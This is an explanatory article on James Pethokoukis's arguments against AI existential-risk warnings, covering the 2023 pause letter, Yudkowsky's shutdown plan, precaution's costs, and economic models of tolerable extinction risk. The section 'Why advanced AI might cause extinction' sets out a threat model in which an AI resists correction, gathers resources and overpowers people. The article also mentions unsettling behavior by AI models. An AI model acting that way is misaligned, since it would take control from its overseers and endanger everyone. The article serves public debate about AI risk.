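# James Pethokoukis's arguments against AI doom and existential risk claims

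## Who James Pethokoukis is and which claims he disputes

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economics and technology who argues that warnings of AI catastrophe have weak support and invite costly regulation. According to Foresight Institute's short profile *James Pethokoukis*, he is a senior fellow and holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favors free markets. The warnings he answers concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He disputes that this risk is large enough to justify halting AI development or making companies ask permission to continue it, though he does not say it is zero.

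### Career, newsletter and book

Pethokoukis came to AI from financial journalism. Before joining AEI, he was the Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, the news agency's commentary arm, and earlier the business editor and economics columnist of US News & World Report, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *James Pethokoukis*. At AEI he analyzes US economic policy and writes for the institute's blog, AEIdeas. He also appears on CNBC. Much of what he publishes at AEI about AI is ordinary business commentary. In *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, posted on November 30, 2026, he argued that established firms will eventually learn to use AI efficiently but that doing so will require patience.

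His longer arguments about catastrophe appear mostly in his Substack newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, and on a podcast of the same name that he started in 2022 and that reached its 105th episode in September 2026. He writes as a columnist, several times a week and often about a new paper or book, and he doesn't run experiments or build economic models. The strength of a given argument therefore usually depends on the work by other people that he draws on.

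The central claim of Pethokoukis's book, *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* (2023), is that technological progress and economic growth make societies rich and capable enough to handle dangers that nobody foresaw. He returned to this claim when he wrote about AI risk in *AI acceleration* (2025). On this view, a wealthy, decently governed country cannot predict every problem, but it does not need to if it has the money and know-how to respond when one arrives. Most of what he says about AI applies this idea.

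### Up Wing and Down Wing

In his writing on AI, Pethokoukis repeatedly sorts people by their attitude to the future into Up Wingers, who welcome technological change and growth, including the discomfort they bring, and Down Wingers, who distrust that change and growth. He set out the distinction in *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing* (2022), where he described the Down Wing outlook as a belief that stagnation is permanent, that one group's gain is another's loss, and that climate change obliges rich countries to live more poorly.

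The futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, also known as FM-2030, coined the term "Up Wing" in the 1970s. Pethokoukis prefers to trace his version to Herman Kahn, who spent the first half of his career thinking about how nuclear war might destroy a civilization. Kahn later turned to forecasting and predicted an age of material abundance in *The Next 200 Years* (1976).

Neither label corresponds to a political party. Pethokoukis identified the socialist novelist Jack London and the conservative statesman Edmund Burke as Up Wing ancestors. His list of American Up Wing achievements includes large government programs such as Social Security, the Marshall Plan and the interstate highways, so he is not a libertarian purist, and his scheme does not rule out public money for AI safety.

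Pethokoukis drew this division between Up Wing and Down Wing thinking before ChatGPT existed, when his main opponents were environmental pessimists. He was already writing elsewhere about what AI might do for the US economy, but the Up Wing essay mentioned it only in passing, as a "super research assistant." By August 2026 AI had become central to the division. If AI proves as powerful as its enthusiasts expect, he wrote in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), the dispute over it may be "the final fight between Up Wing and Down Wing thinking." By then he was arguing with people on several sides. *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026) answered Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist who had argued against AI in *Compact*, a magazine that publishes critics of liberalism from left and right. A month later, *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*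 (2026) addressed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The abundance movement wants government to make it easier to build housing and clean energy, and in 2022 he had counted two of its best-known writers, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, as examples of Up Wing politics.

That last dispute points to a weakness in the labels, which describe temperaments. Many people who fear AI are otherwise keen on technology, and some build AI for a living. Calling someone Down Wing may explain why a warning appeals to them, but it doesn't show whether the warning is correct.

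### The pause letter

The public argument that Pethokoukis joined took shape on March 29, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most powerful AI model available to the public. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

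During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, enforced by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Work on AI in general would continue. The full text, which Stein-Perlman (2023) reposted the same day in *FLI open letter*, also contains requests to policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. The letter's concerns included propaganda and lost jobs as well as the possibility that nonhuman minds might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us."

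The letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This demand is the important one for Pethokoukis's argument because it concerns the burden of proof. It is close to the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it to be safe. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning and the letter's most eminent scientific signatory, made the connection himself in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he complained that labs were accelerating at the expense of that principle.

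Other prominent signatories were the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, counted more than 1,000 names, including at least four Google employees and nobody from OpenAI, but could not confirm that all were genuine. Two days later, Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that pranksters had added false names before the planned release, said it had since checked the names at the top of the list, and noted that not every signatory agreed with the whole text. The letter is good evidence that serious researchers were alarmed, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about extinction, because a person could sign it out of concern for elections or employment.

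### Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. In a response published in TIME the same day, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of specialized chips used to train AI models, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.

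Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement drew the most attention. He wrote that if a country that had not signed the agreement built a forbidden cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. He was describing a government policy backed by the threat of force, as some arms control is, and did not call for private violence or any particular strike.

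His plan was severe because he expected everyone on Earth to die if work continued under existing conditions. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that learning to make a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long, so six months would not be enough. He also argued that engineers could not proceed by trial and error, as they do with bridges or aircraft, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Someone who expects extinction will accept enormous sacrifices to prevent it, but someone who puts the chance at a few percent may find the plan reckless, since it raises the danger of nuclear war to lower another danger.

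Pethokoukis treats the two demands as closer than they look. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, he warned readers that some worriers who use mild terms like "pauses" and "guardrails" want AI development to end altogether. That is true of Yudkowsky, but the letter's signatories asked for a limited stop and looked forward to a long period of enjoying the AI that already existed.

### Why advanced AI might cause extinction

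Both texts draw on an argument that people had been making for years. Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers presented a version of it to the public in 2014. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. That work includes AI research, so at some point the systems could speed up their own improvement.
2. Engineers do not write a goal into such a system line by line. They train it, by rewarding some outputs over others and making a vast number of small adjustments. The result may pursue something that merely went along with high scores in training, and which its makers never wanted. (Whether AI systems have goals in the relevant sense is itself in dispute.)
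3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls money, computers and energy. A capable system would therefore have a reason to resist correction and gather resources, even if nobody trained it to want power. If it plans better than people do, they cannot count on stopping it.
4. People could then die because they stood in the way, or because the system put the land and energy they live on to some other use. It would need no hatred of them. And the loss would be permanent.

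The conclusion requires all four steps, and most of the disagreement over p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, is about how likely each step is. An unstated fifth step goes from "this could happen" to "we should slow down." Someone can grant that the first four are possible and still reject the fifth because they think delay has its own dangers or that governments would manage it badly. This is roughly Pethokoukis's position, which is why he writes much more about the downsides of caution than about the inner workings of AI.

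People also worry about AI risks other than loss of control. Pethokoukis's *AI acceleration* discusses *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner thought engineers could solve the problem of wayward goals. He was more afraid that superintelligence would make new weapons of mass destruction cheap or give an authoritarian state a decisive lead. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the worst version of the second outcome a "world in chains", a global tyranny with surveillance so complete that no one could ever overthrow it. The definition of existential risk includes this outcome as well as extinction because humanity would survive but lose its prospects.

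More people have voiced such fears since March 2023. Two months after the pause letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing progress if necessary, but they did not request a pause. They wrote that each company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

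### Effective altruism and its money

Many of the organizations that developed these arguments grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces EA to two small nonprofits in Oxford. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, helped people find the most effective charities and pledge a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, gave advice on choosing a career.

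Effective altruists compare causes by asking how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and how much an extra dollar would help. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing, so by this measure even slightly reducing its probability is worth a great deal. In the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on the risk from AI, so each extra dollar looked unusually valuable. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It first funded technical research, and later think tank work on policy and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government offices.

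That money gave the movement influence in Washington and made it a target of criticism there. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on the capital's AI debate, described the movement's influence at institutions such as the RAND Corporation, a research group with long ties to the US military. One AI and biosecurity researcher, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding, told the reporter that policymakers were coming to accept existential risk through repetition, often with little evidence. This is one unnamed person's impression of how the idea spread, and the idea could be right even if patronage helped spread it.

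Pethokoukis belongs to the progress movement, whose members study how societies grow richer and more inventive and want them to do it faster. The movement overlaps socially with effective altruism and shares its interest in the long run, but the two differ in method, according to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*. Effective altruists will follow a chain of reasoning far past the available data and assign a probability to the result. People in the progress movement tend to doubt that anyone can foresee or steer the distant future, and they may decline to give a probability when too much is unknown.

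### What Pethokoukis favors

Shortly after the appeal from AI company employees, Pethokoukis wrote in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), "Yes, I'm in favor of continued AI progress." He opposes pauses and any requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. In spring 2026 the Trump administration, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, began to consider formal oversight. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), whose title gives his alternative, Pethokoukis responded "Yikes" to the idea of a process like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He accepts that catastrophe is possible, prefers regulation aimed at particular dangers to a general slowdown, and has backed some public spending on safety research. He has also reported evidence against his own side, such as the Stanford economist Chad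 Jones's finding that people who dislike risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain alone. But he concluded overall in *AI acceleration* that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

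## Evidence from history and politics: what precaution costs

The week the pause letter appeared, Pethokoukis (2023) responded with *No to the AI Pause*. He asked what would have happened if scientists had stopped work in the late 2010s on mRNA, then a radical new vaccine technology, and whether a halt to atomic weapons research in the 1930s would have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946. Two days before the letter came out, he had written that generative AI might end half a century of slow US productivity growth.

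Pethokoukis conceded that he was "not an AI technologist," and he declined to treat the letter as a trick by companies that had fallen behind. He objected mainly to the better-safe-than-sorry principle, which he feared would "one day push for a permanent pause" before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. He also raised geopolitics without apology, citing former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's view that the first country to develop AGI would gain a massive advantage.

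The mRNA comparison exaggerates what the signatories wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not have covered AI systems already on the market, so medical researchers could have kept using them. The atomic comparison is an odd choice for Pethokoukis, because someone worried about AI could cite it just as readily. The Manhattan Project may have shortened one war, but it also gave people their first practical means of destroying civilization.

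His worry about permanence is harder to dismiss, and people outside his political camp shared it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked the signatories when they would ever know it was safe to resume. Past moratoriums have varied in length. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed under safety rules soon afterward. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste, and the ban was still in place nearly fifty years later. A moratorium that ends only when someone supplies proof can last indefinitely. The letter named no end date and put the burden of proof on developers, so his worry had some basis in the text.

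Pethokoukis did not discuss Yudkowsky's shutdown plan in that essay. Three people who had served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI responded to the plan a week later in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), on the blog of Pethokoukis's institute, AEI. They called instead for a pause on "dystopian AI thinking" and recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its program. The Soviet case is a fair warning that governments cheat on safety agreements, but cheating on an AI agreement might be harder because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

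### From frightening stories to lost progress

About a year later, in *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, Pethokoukis described more fully how he thinks precaution does harm. Gloomy stories about the future make voters and officials fearful, and fearful officials write restrictive rules. The rules slow growth, and slow growth makes gloomy stories more believable. He calls this an "idea trap" and thinks the United States fell into one around 1970, when films such as *Planet of the Apes* and *Soylent Green* crowded out the optimism of *Star Trek*.

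He added a second feedback loop, which he took from Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University. Complying with AI rules costs money, so small companies drop out and a few large ones remain. Those companies become so powerful that regulators feel they must intervene again, which raises costs and drives out more competitors.

There is good evidence that rules can cause long delays. Pethokoukis's favorite example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. He blames it for delaying the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which workers began in 1967 and did not finish until 1979, after biologists had found an endangered fish, the snail darter, in the river. He is only partly right, because NEPA lawsuits did stop work for a time, but the Supreme Court relied on the Endangered Species Act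 when it ruled against the dam in 1978. He also complains more broadly that Congress has barely changed NEPA in half a century, even though, in his view, its drawbacks were obvious almost at once.

Pethokoukis supports his claim about incumbents with evidence from Europe. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), he said that smaller technology firms appeared to attract less venture capital after the European Union introduced its data privacy law. Bronwyn Howell, an AEI colleague who studies the regulation of new technologies, added that only very wealthy companies may be able to afford to comply with the EU's AI rules.

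The losses are also hard to see. Pethokoukis interviewed Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, about the pause letter. Castro said that officials dread headlines about self-driving car crashes, even if such cars reduce deaths overall, but that deaths caused by delays in adopting safer cars don't make headlines.

The weakest step in this argument is the first, that forecasts of catastrophe lead to rules. Goldman gave four reasons why regulators have been harder on generative AI than they were on the internet in the 1990s, and Pethokoukis endorsed them all. Only one involves fear of AI itself, which Goldman attributed to decades of dystopian films. The others are a general backlash against technology companies, partisan suspicion of any new publishing tool, and large AI firms that may welcome regulation because it protects their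 position. The rules Goldman feared were mostly attempts to control what chatbots may say, and legislators can support those without being worried about extinction.

Extinction forecasts can also influence policy more directly, though Pethokoukis's argument does not depend on this. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups, most linked to effective altruism, had recently appeared in Washington, and that some were pushing for limits on advanced models.

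Pethokoukis blames more than regulation for the slowdown that began in the 1970s. In Metacast's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast*, he named two "screamingly obvious" mistakes, the first being that the country stopped spending on research the way it had in the 1960s.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power looks like the best precedent for Pethokoukis's argument, because it was a promising technology that frightened people and then stalled. He uses it carefully. In 2024 he told Howell that one American reactor had just started up and no more were on the way, and said only that "you can make an argument regulation played a role."

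The economist John Cochrane (2021) made the stronger claim: "Regulation killed this industry." Drawing on an essay by the writer Jason Crawford, he wrote that nuclear electricity should have reached a price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, cheaper than coal. He noted that approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Those fees are too small to be the main problem. They come to a few hundred million dollars, which is one or two percent of the more than $30 billion that the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost. According to Cochrane, the more damaging rule is that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Regulators treat a safety measure as reasonable as long as nuclear power still costs roughly as much as other electricity. So if engineers find a way to build a cheaper plant, regulators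 can demand more protection until the saving is gone.

This explanation fits the timing better than public panic does. The best-known scare came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier, according to Reason's *We Need More Three Mile Islands* (2024). But American construction costs had already risen sharply by then, according to Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, which considers earlier regulation a more likely cause. France, Japan and Korea had no comparable rise, so the cause was something particular to the United States.

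Regulation does not fully explain the cost of nuclear power, however. Noahpinion also looked at China and found that reactor costs had fallen only very gradually, while the costs of solar panels and batteries had dropped steeply. Reactors may not get much cheaper as more are built. In that case, lighter rules would have prevented the sharp rise in US costs but would not have produced the abundant cheap power that Cochrane had in mind.

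Three Mile Island also supports the argument that people who want AI to advance quickly should want strong safety work, because one disaster could turn the public against the technology. More than half of Americans favored expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, and the accident shattered that support, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Like Pethokoukis, CNAS (2025) opposed heavy rules based on speculative fears, but it warned that neglecting major risks could lead to "AI's Chernobyl moment" and leave the country behind.

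Some of the disputed rules may also be worth their cost. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, defend ALARA against pressure from AI companies that want new power plants quickly, arguing that critics have no well-researched and tested alternative. The nuclear record does support Pethokoukis on a narrower point, that a safety standard without a fixed stopping point can absorb any gain in efficiency. A law that required AI companies to make models "as safe as reasonably achievable" could have the same defect.

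### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In all these cases people survived to notice the error. Congress can amend NEPA, and a country that built too few reactors can build more. Nobody could correct the failure that Yudkowsky described in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, because everyone would be dead. If he is right, a long list of cases in which caution did harm is weak evidence against caution about AI, because years of lost growth are a far smaller harm than extinction. The existing laws that Pethokoukis listed for Howell, such as product recalls, negligence and liability for defective designs, mostly apply after someone has been hurt.

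Pethokoukis comes nearest to an answer in *AI acceleration*, where he borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can never act. He adds an economic argument that moving faster can shorten the time a society spends in danger. Wildavsky's point is an argument against demanding certainty, but many people who want AI to slow down would settle for a low probability of disaster. Pethokoukis is also confident that rich countries can solve problems as they arise, which assumes that the problems arrive slowly enough to solve.

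In July 2025, Pethokoukis wrote about a RAND study of three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and runaway climate engineering. He concluded that the scenarios were implausible but not impossible, according to the website Personal Learnings' annotated guide to his newsletter, *Faster, Please!* RAND's researchers had stressed that killing everyone would take great capability and determined intent, whether human or machine. If extinction takes that much sustained effort, people may get warnings along the way.

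Yet Pethokoukis reasons about China much as Yudkowsky reasons about AI. The same month, he wrote that a world shaped by Chinese AGI would be "far worse and possibly irreparable" for human freedom, and he treats this as a reason to act before the danger is certain. If a possibly permanent loss justifies early action against a rival state, he needs to explain why it does not justify early action against uncontrolled AI. He could say that Chinese ambitions are easier to observe than a machine's future goals, but that argument is about how likely the dangers are, not about the downsides of precaution.

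### Talks and report cards

By 2025 he was proposing government action. "Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence," published that May, argued that Washington should already be talking to Beijing about what happens after someone builds AGI. He wrote it in response to unsettling behavior by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. As Personal Learnings summarizes it, he drew on RAND's Cold War studies of Soviet thinking to show that two governments can both grasp the stakes and still misread each other. He still rejected a preemptive pause. The Cold War is a mixed precedent for that position, since American and Soviet negotiators eventually agreed to limit their weapons as well as discuss them.

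Two months later he faulted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, most of which he liked, for its silence on how to govern AGI.

Pethokoukis made his main domestic proposal in May 2026, during the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. In "AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip," he argued that existing law already covers most uses of AI and that an approval process would entrench the biggest companies. He proposed instead that developers publish their safety practices and that independent outsiders verify them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a similar recommendation on Pethokoukis's podcast the previous September, calling for transparency, outside audits, and rules that grow stricter as models grow more capable.

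A report card would cost far less than licensing and would give officials better information than they have now. It could also reduce the false sense of security that worried Pethokoukis in 2024, when he suggested to Howell that politicians might pass an AI law, congratulate themselves and do nothing more. But a bad grade helps only if customers, investors or courts respond to it before the model causes serious harm.

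### The 2026 debate over pacing

Pethokoukis changed one of his predictions in July 2026. In a post titled "Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown," he allowed that the industry might end up restraining itself. He had doubted it until then, Pethokoukis explained in his weekly summary, for five reasons:

- he had watched Washington try and fail to regulate social media;
- AI's potential benefits were too large to give up;
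- the parties were too polarized;
- the Trump administration could not pull off a major governance effort;
- the United States was competing with China.

Without government in the lead, he had not expected companies that seek profits to slow down by themselves.

These reasons sit awkwardly with his fears of 2023. If Washington is too divided and too eager for AI's benefits to delay it much, then a temporary pause was never likely to harden into a permanent one. He can reply that clumsy rules may still do damage short of a halt, and that states can act when Congress does not. But he was warning about the cost of federal restraint while privately or publicly doubting that much of it would happen. (He has also argued that talk of doom makes people passive, which would weaken the link between fear and regulation further.)

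He changed his mind because of several events, including warnings from chief executives, the AI company employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and a backlash against data centers. He took the letter as a sign that the companies recognized their collective action problem, in which none will slow down alone. He also cited an observer's warning that ordinary people would interpret complaints about "competitive pressure" as an admission that the companies did not want to stop making money.

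On Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, the expected arrival of AGI kept moving later despite frequent news of rapid progress. He suggested that forecasters may have been expecting a slowdown, or "paced development," all along, though he called this only a theory worth considering. Forecasters may instead have moved their dates because they doubted that impressive models would meet the question's strict definition of AGI. Asking them for two dates, one with a deliberate slowdown and one without, would help separate the explanations.

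By September, Pethokoukis was again attributing calls for restraint to temperament. Introducing his article on proposals to ban superintelligence permanently, he described an aversion, found across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption of "technology-driven market capitalism," and called the proposals inevitable. That may describe some supporters of a ban, but it poorly describes people who build frontier models and own shares in the companies that sell them. In 2023, he had pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the pause letter. But on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

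Goldman's point about incumbents gives Pethokoukis a better explanation for executives' support for limits than temperament does. A limit on the strongest models could keep today's leaders ahead. Executives' support is therefore ambiguous evidence, and the details of a proposal matter more than who backs it. A cap that restricts the leaders first hurts them, while an expensive licensing process hurts their smaller rivals more. The employees' letter is harder to explain as self-interest, because slower progress could reduce the value of the signatories' shares.

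Congress was by then considering measures much stronger than Pethokoukis's report card, which would let a company release a model that had received a failing grade. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of them law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the permission slip that Pethokoukis opposes, since it would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which should make it easier for him to accept. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.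 Pethokoukis has said liability is among the remedies he prefers, but the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

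## Evidence from economic models: how much extinction risk is worth taking

Economists try to compare the benefits of growth with the danger of extinction on one scale, a comparison that the history of dams and reactors can't settle. They assign a number to well-being at each level of consumption, set extinction at zero, and ask which gambles a society should accept. Pethokoukis wrote about three such models in 2025. He disputed one, used another to argue for faster AI, and used the third to argue that warnings of doom backfire.

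### An acceptable gamble

Suppose a technology would make everyone richer but has a probability *d* of killing everyone at the outset. If U stands for well-being, a society should accept the gamble when

(1 − *d*) × U(new) ≥ U(old).

The most risk it should tolerate is therefore 1 − U(old)/U(new).

In this illustration, a 1 percent rise in today's consumption adds 0.01 units of value, and life at today's consumption is worth 6 units. A year of life is then worth six years of consumption, which is roughly in line with official practice. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, converts to 180 years of average consumption for someone with about 40 years left.

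If consumption rises tenfold, the gain in well-being depends on risk aversion, which in these models also determines how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), the rise adds 2.3 units, so life is worth 8.3 and the society should tolerate a 28 percent risk. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life is then worth 6.9 after the tenfold rise, and the tolerable risk falls to 13 percent. Unlimited wealth would raise the tolerable risk only to 14 percent.

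Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. A society with the preferences in this example could accept a risk of that size and go ahead. But the example ignores future generations, and it only allows a choice between taking the whole gamble and giving up the technology.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's figure is so much lower

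Pethokoukis addressed a far stricter result in "The economics of AI apocalypse" (March 2025). Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the growth that transformative AI could bring. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

The two economists calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that, if they don't, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Setting all four at 50 percent gives a p(doom) of about 19 percent. The economists offer no forecast of their own.

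The model's planner compares two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no existential risk. With a takeover, growth could reach 30 percent a year, because slow human decisions no longer hold the economy back, but everyone might die. The planner discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year. In the version Pethokoukis read, which assumed a risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept a takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction was below about 1 in 100,000. If extinction was certain but delayed, the planner would accept a takeover only if extinction was at least 379 years away.

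The illustration above also used a risk aversion of 2 and gave 13 percent, so risk aversion alone can't explain the gap. Most of the gap arises because Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With consumption measured in multiples of subsistence and a risk aversion of 2, well-being today is 1 minus 1/47,000, or 0.99998, and it can never exceed 1. Unlimited consumption could add only 0.00002, so almost no risk is worth taking to get it.

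These assumptions value a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption, or $2.6 billion for an average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year. If subsistence were instead a hundredth of today's consumption, or $560 a year, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 0.5 percent, nearly 500 times higher.

| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk in the illustration | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model | Value of a year of life implied by their model, in years of consumption |
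|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.001% | 47,000 |

### Pethokoukis's objections

Pethokoukis complained that the conclusions depend entirely on assumptions about risk and future value "that can't be proven," and that slightly different assumptions give different recommendations. The paper's April 2026 revision supports his point. Growiec and Prettner lowered their standard value for risk aversion from 2 to 1.5, and the tolerable risk rose to 0.28 percent, more than 200 times the earlier figure.

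But he goes too far in treating the assumptions as untestable. Economists can compare a model's value of life with what people pay for safety, and the illustration does much better on that test than Growiec and Prettner's model. The illustration's 13 percent may still be too high. People who accept a small risk to their own lives may not accept the same risk to everyone's, and Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that living things should fear a danger that strikes all of them at once more than one that strikes them separately. Even Growiec and Prettner's revised threshold is far below the researchers' median estimates, so a planner who accepted both would not build the technology.

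Pethokoukis also thought the paper too dismissive of dangers that exist without advanced AI, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, which AI might help reduce. Growiec and Prettner reply in the revision that AI could raise those dangers as easily as lower them. They add that natural hazards alone would probably leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. AI without guaranteed safety, they argue, would probably leave "mere decades." Their reply depends on this last estimate, which assumes a high p(doom), the point in dispute.

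This objection of Pethokoukis's is stronger if it takes ordinary death into account. Jones reports from his own 2024 paper that fairly large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. In the illustration with a risk aversion of 2, doubling the years people have left would raise the tolerable risk from 13 to about 57 percent. Nearly everyone alive will die within a century anyway, so a long extension of life is worth a great deal to them. The calculation leaves out the descendants who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

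(Pethokoukis also repeated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that AI has no desires. If correct, it lowers the probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't change how much risk to accept.)

### Paying for safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculated that society would give up around 90 percent of its consumption to avoid extinction. They used logarithmic utility, the case most favorable to taking risks. Their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to prevent certain extinction a century after an AI takeover.

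Pethokoukis described such a sacrifice as "essentially most of our economic output," which makes it sound like a return to poverty. But the economy in the model grows 30 percent a year, so people living on an eighth of its output would reach each level of consumption about seven years later than they otherwise would. Growiec and Prettner encouraged the impression of poverty by converting the 92 percent into $17.3 trillion a year for the United States, based on 2023 consumption.

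Pethokoukis took the paper as a case for ending AI development. The paper does conclude that its planner would often refuse to build transformative AI, but it recommends a large and immediate increase in safety research. Pethokoukis thought its most practical use was to support spending somewhat more on that research. He wrote that "a federally funded moonshot on AI safety might be warranted," an idea he had already raised in his 2023 book, but did not say how much it should cost. For the time being, he advised people to "proceed carefully" and adjust as the technology develops.

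Pethokoukis reported Jones's numbers without disputing them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending eliminated that risk.

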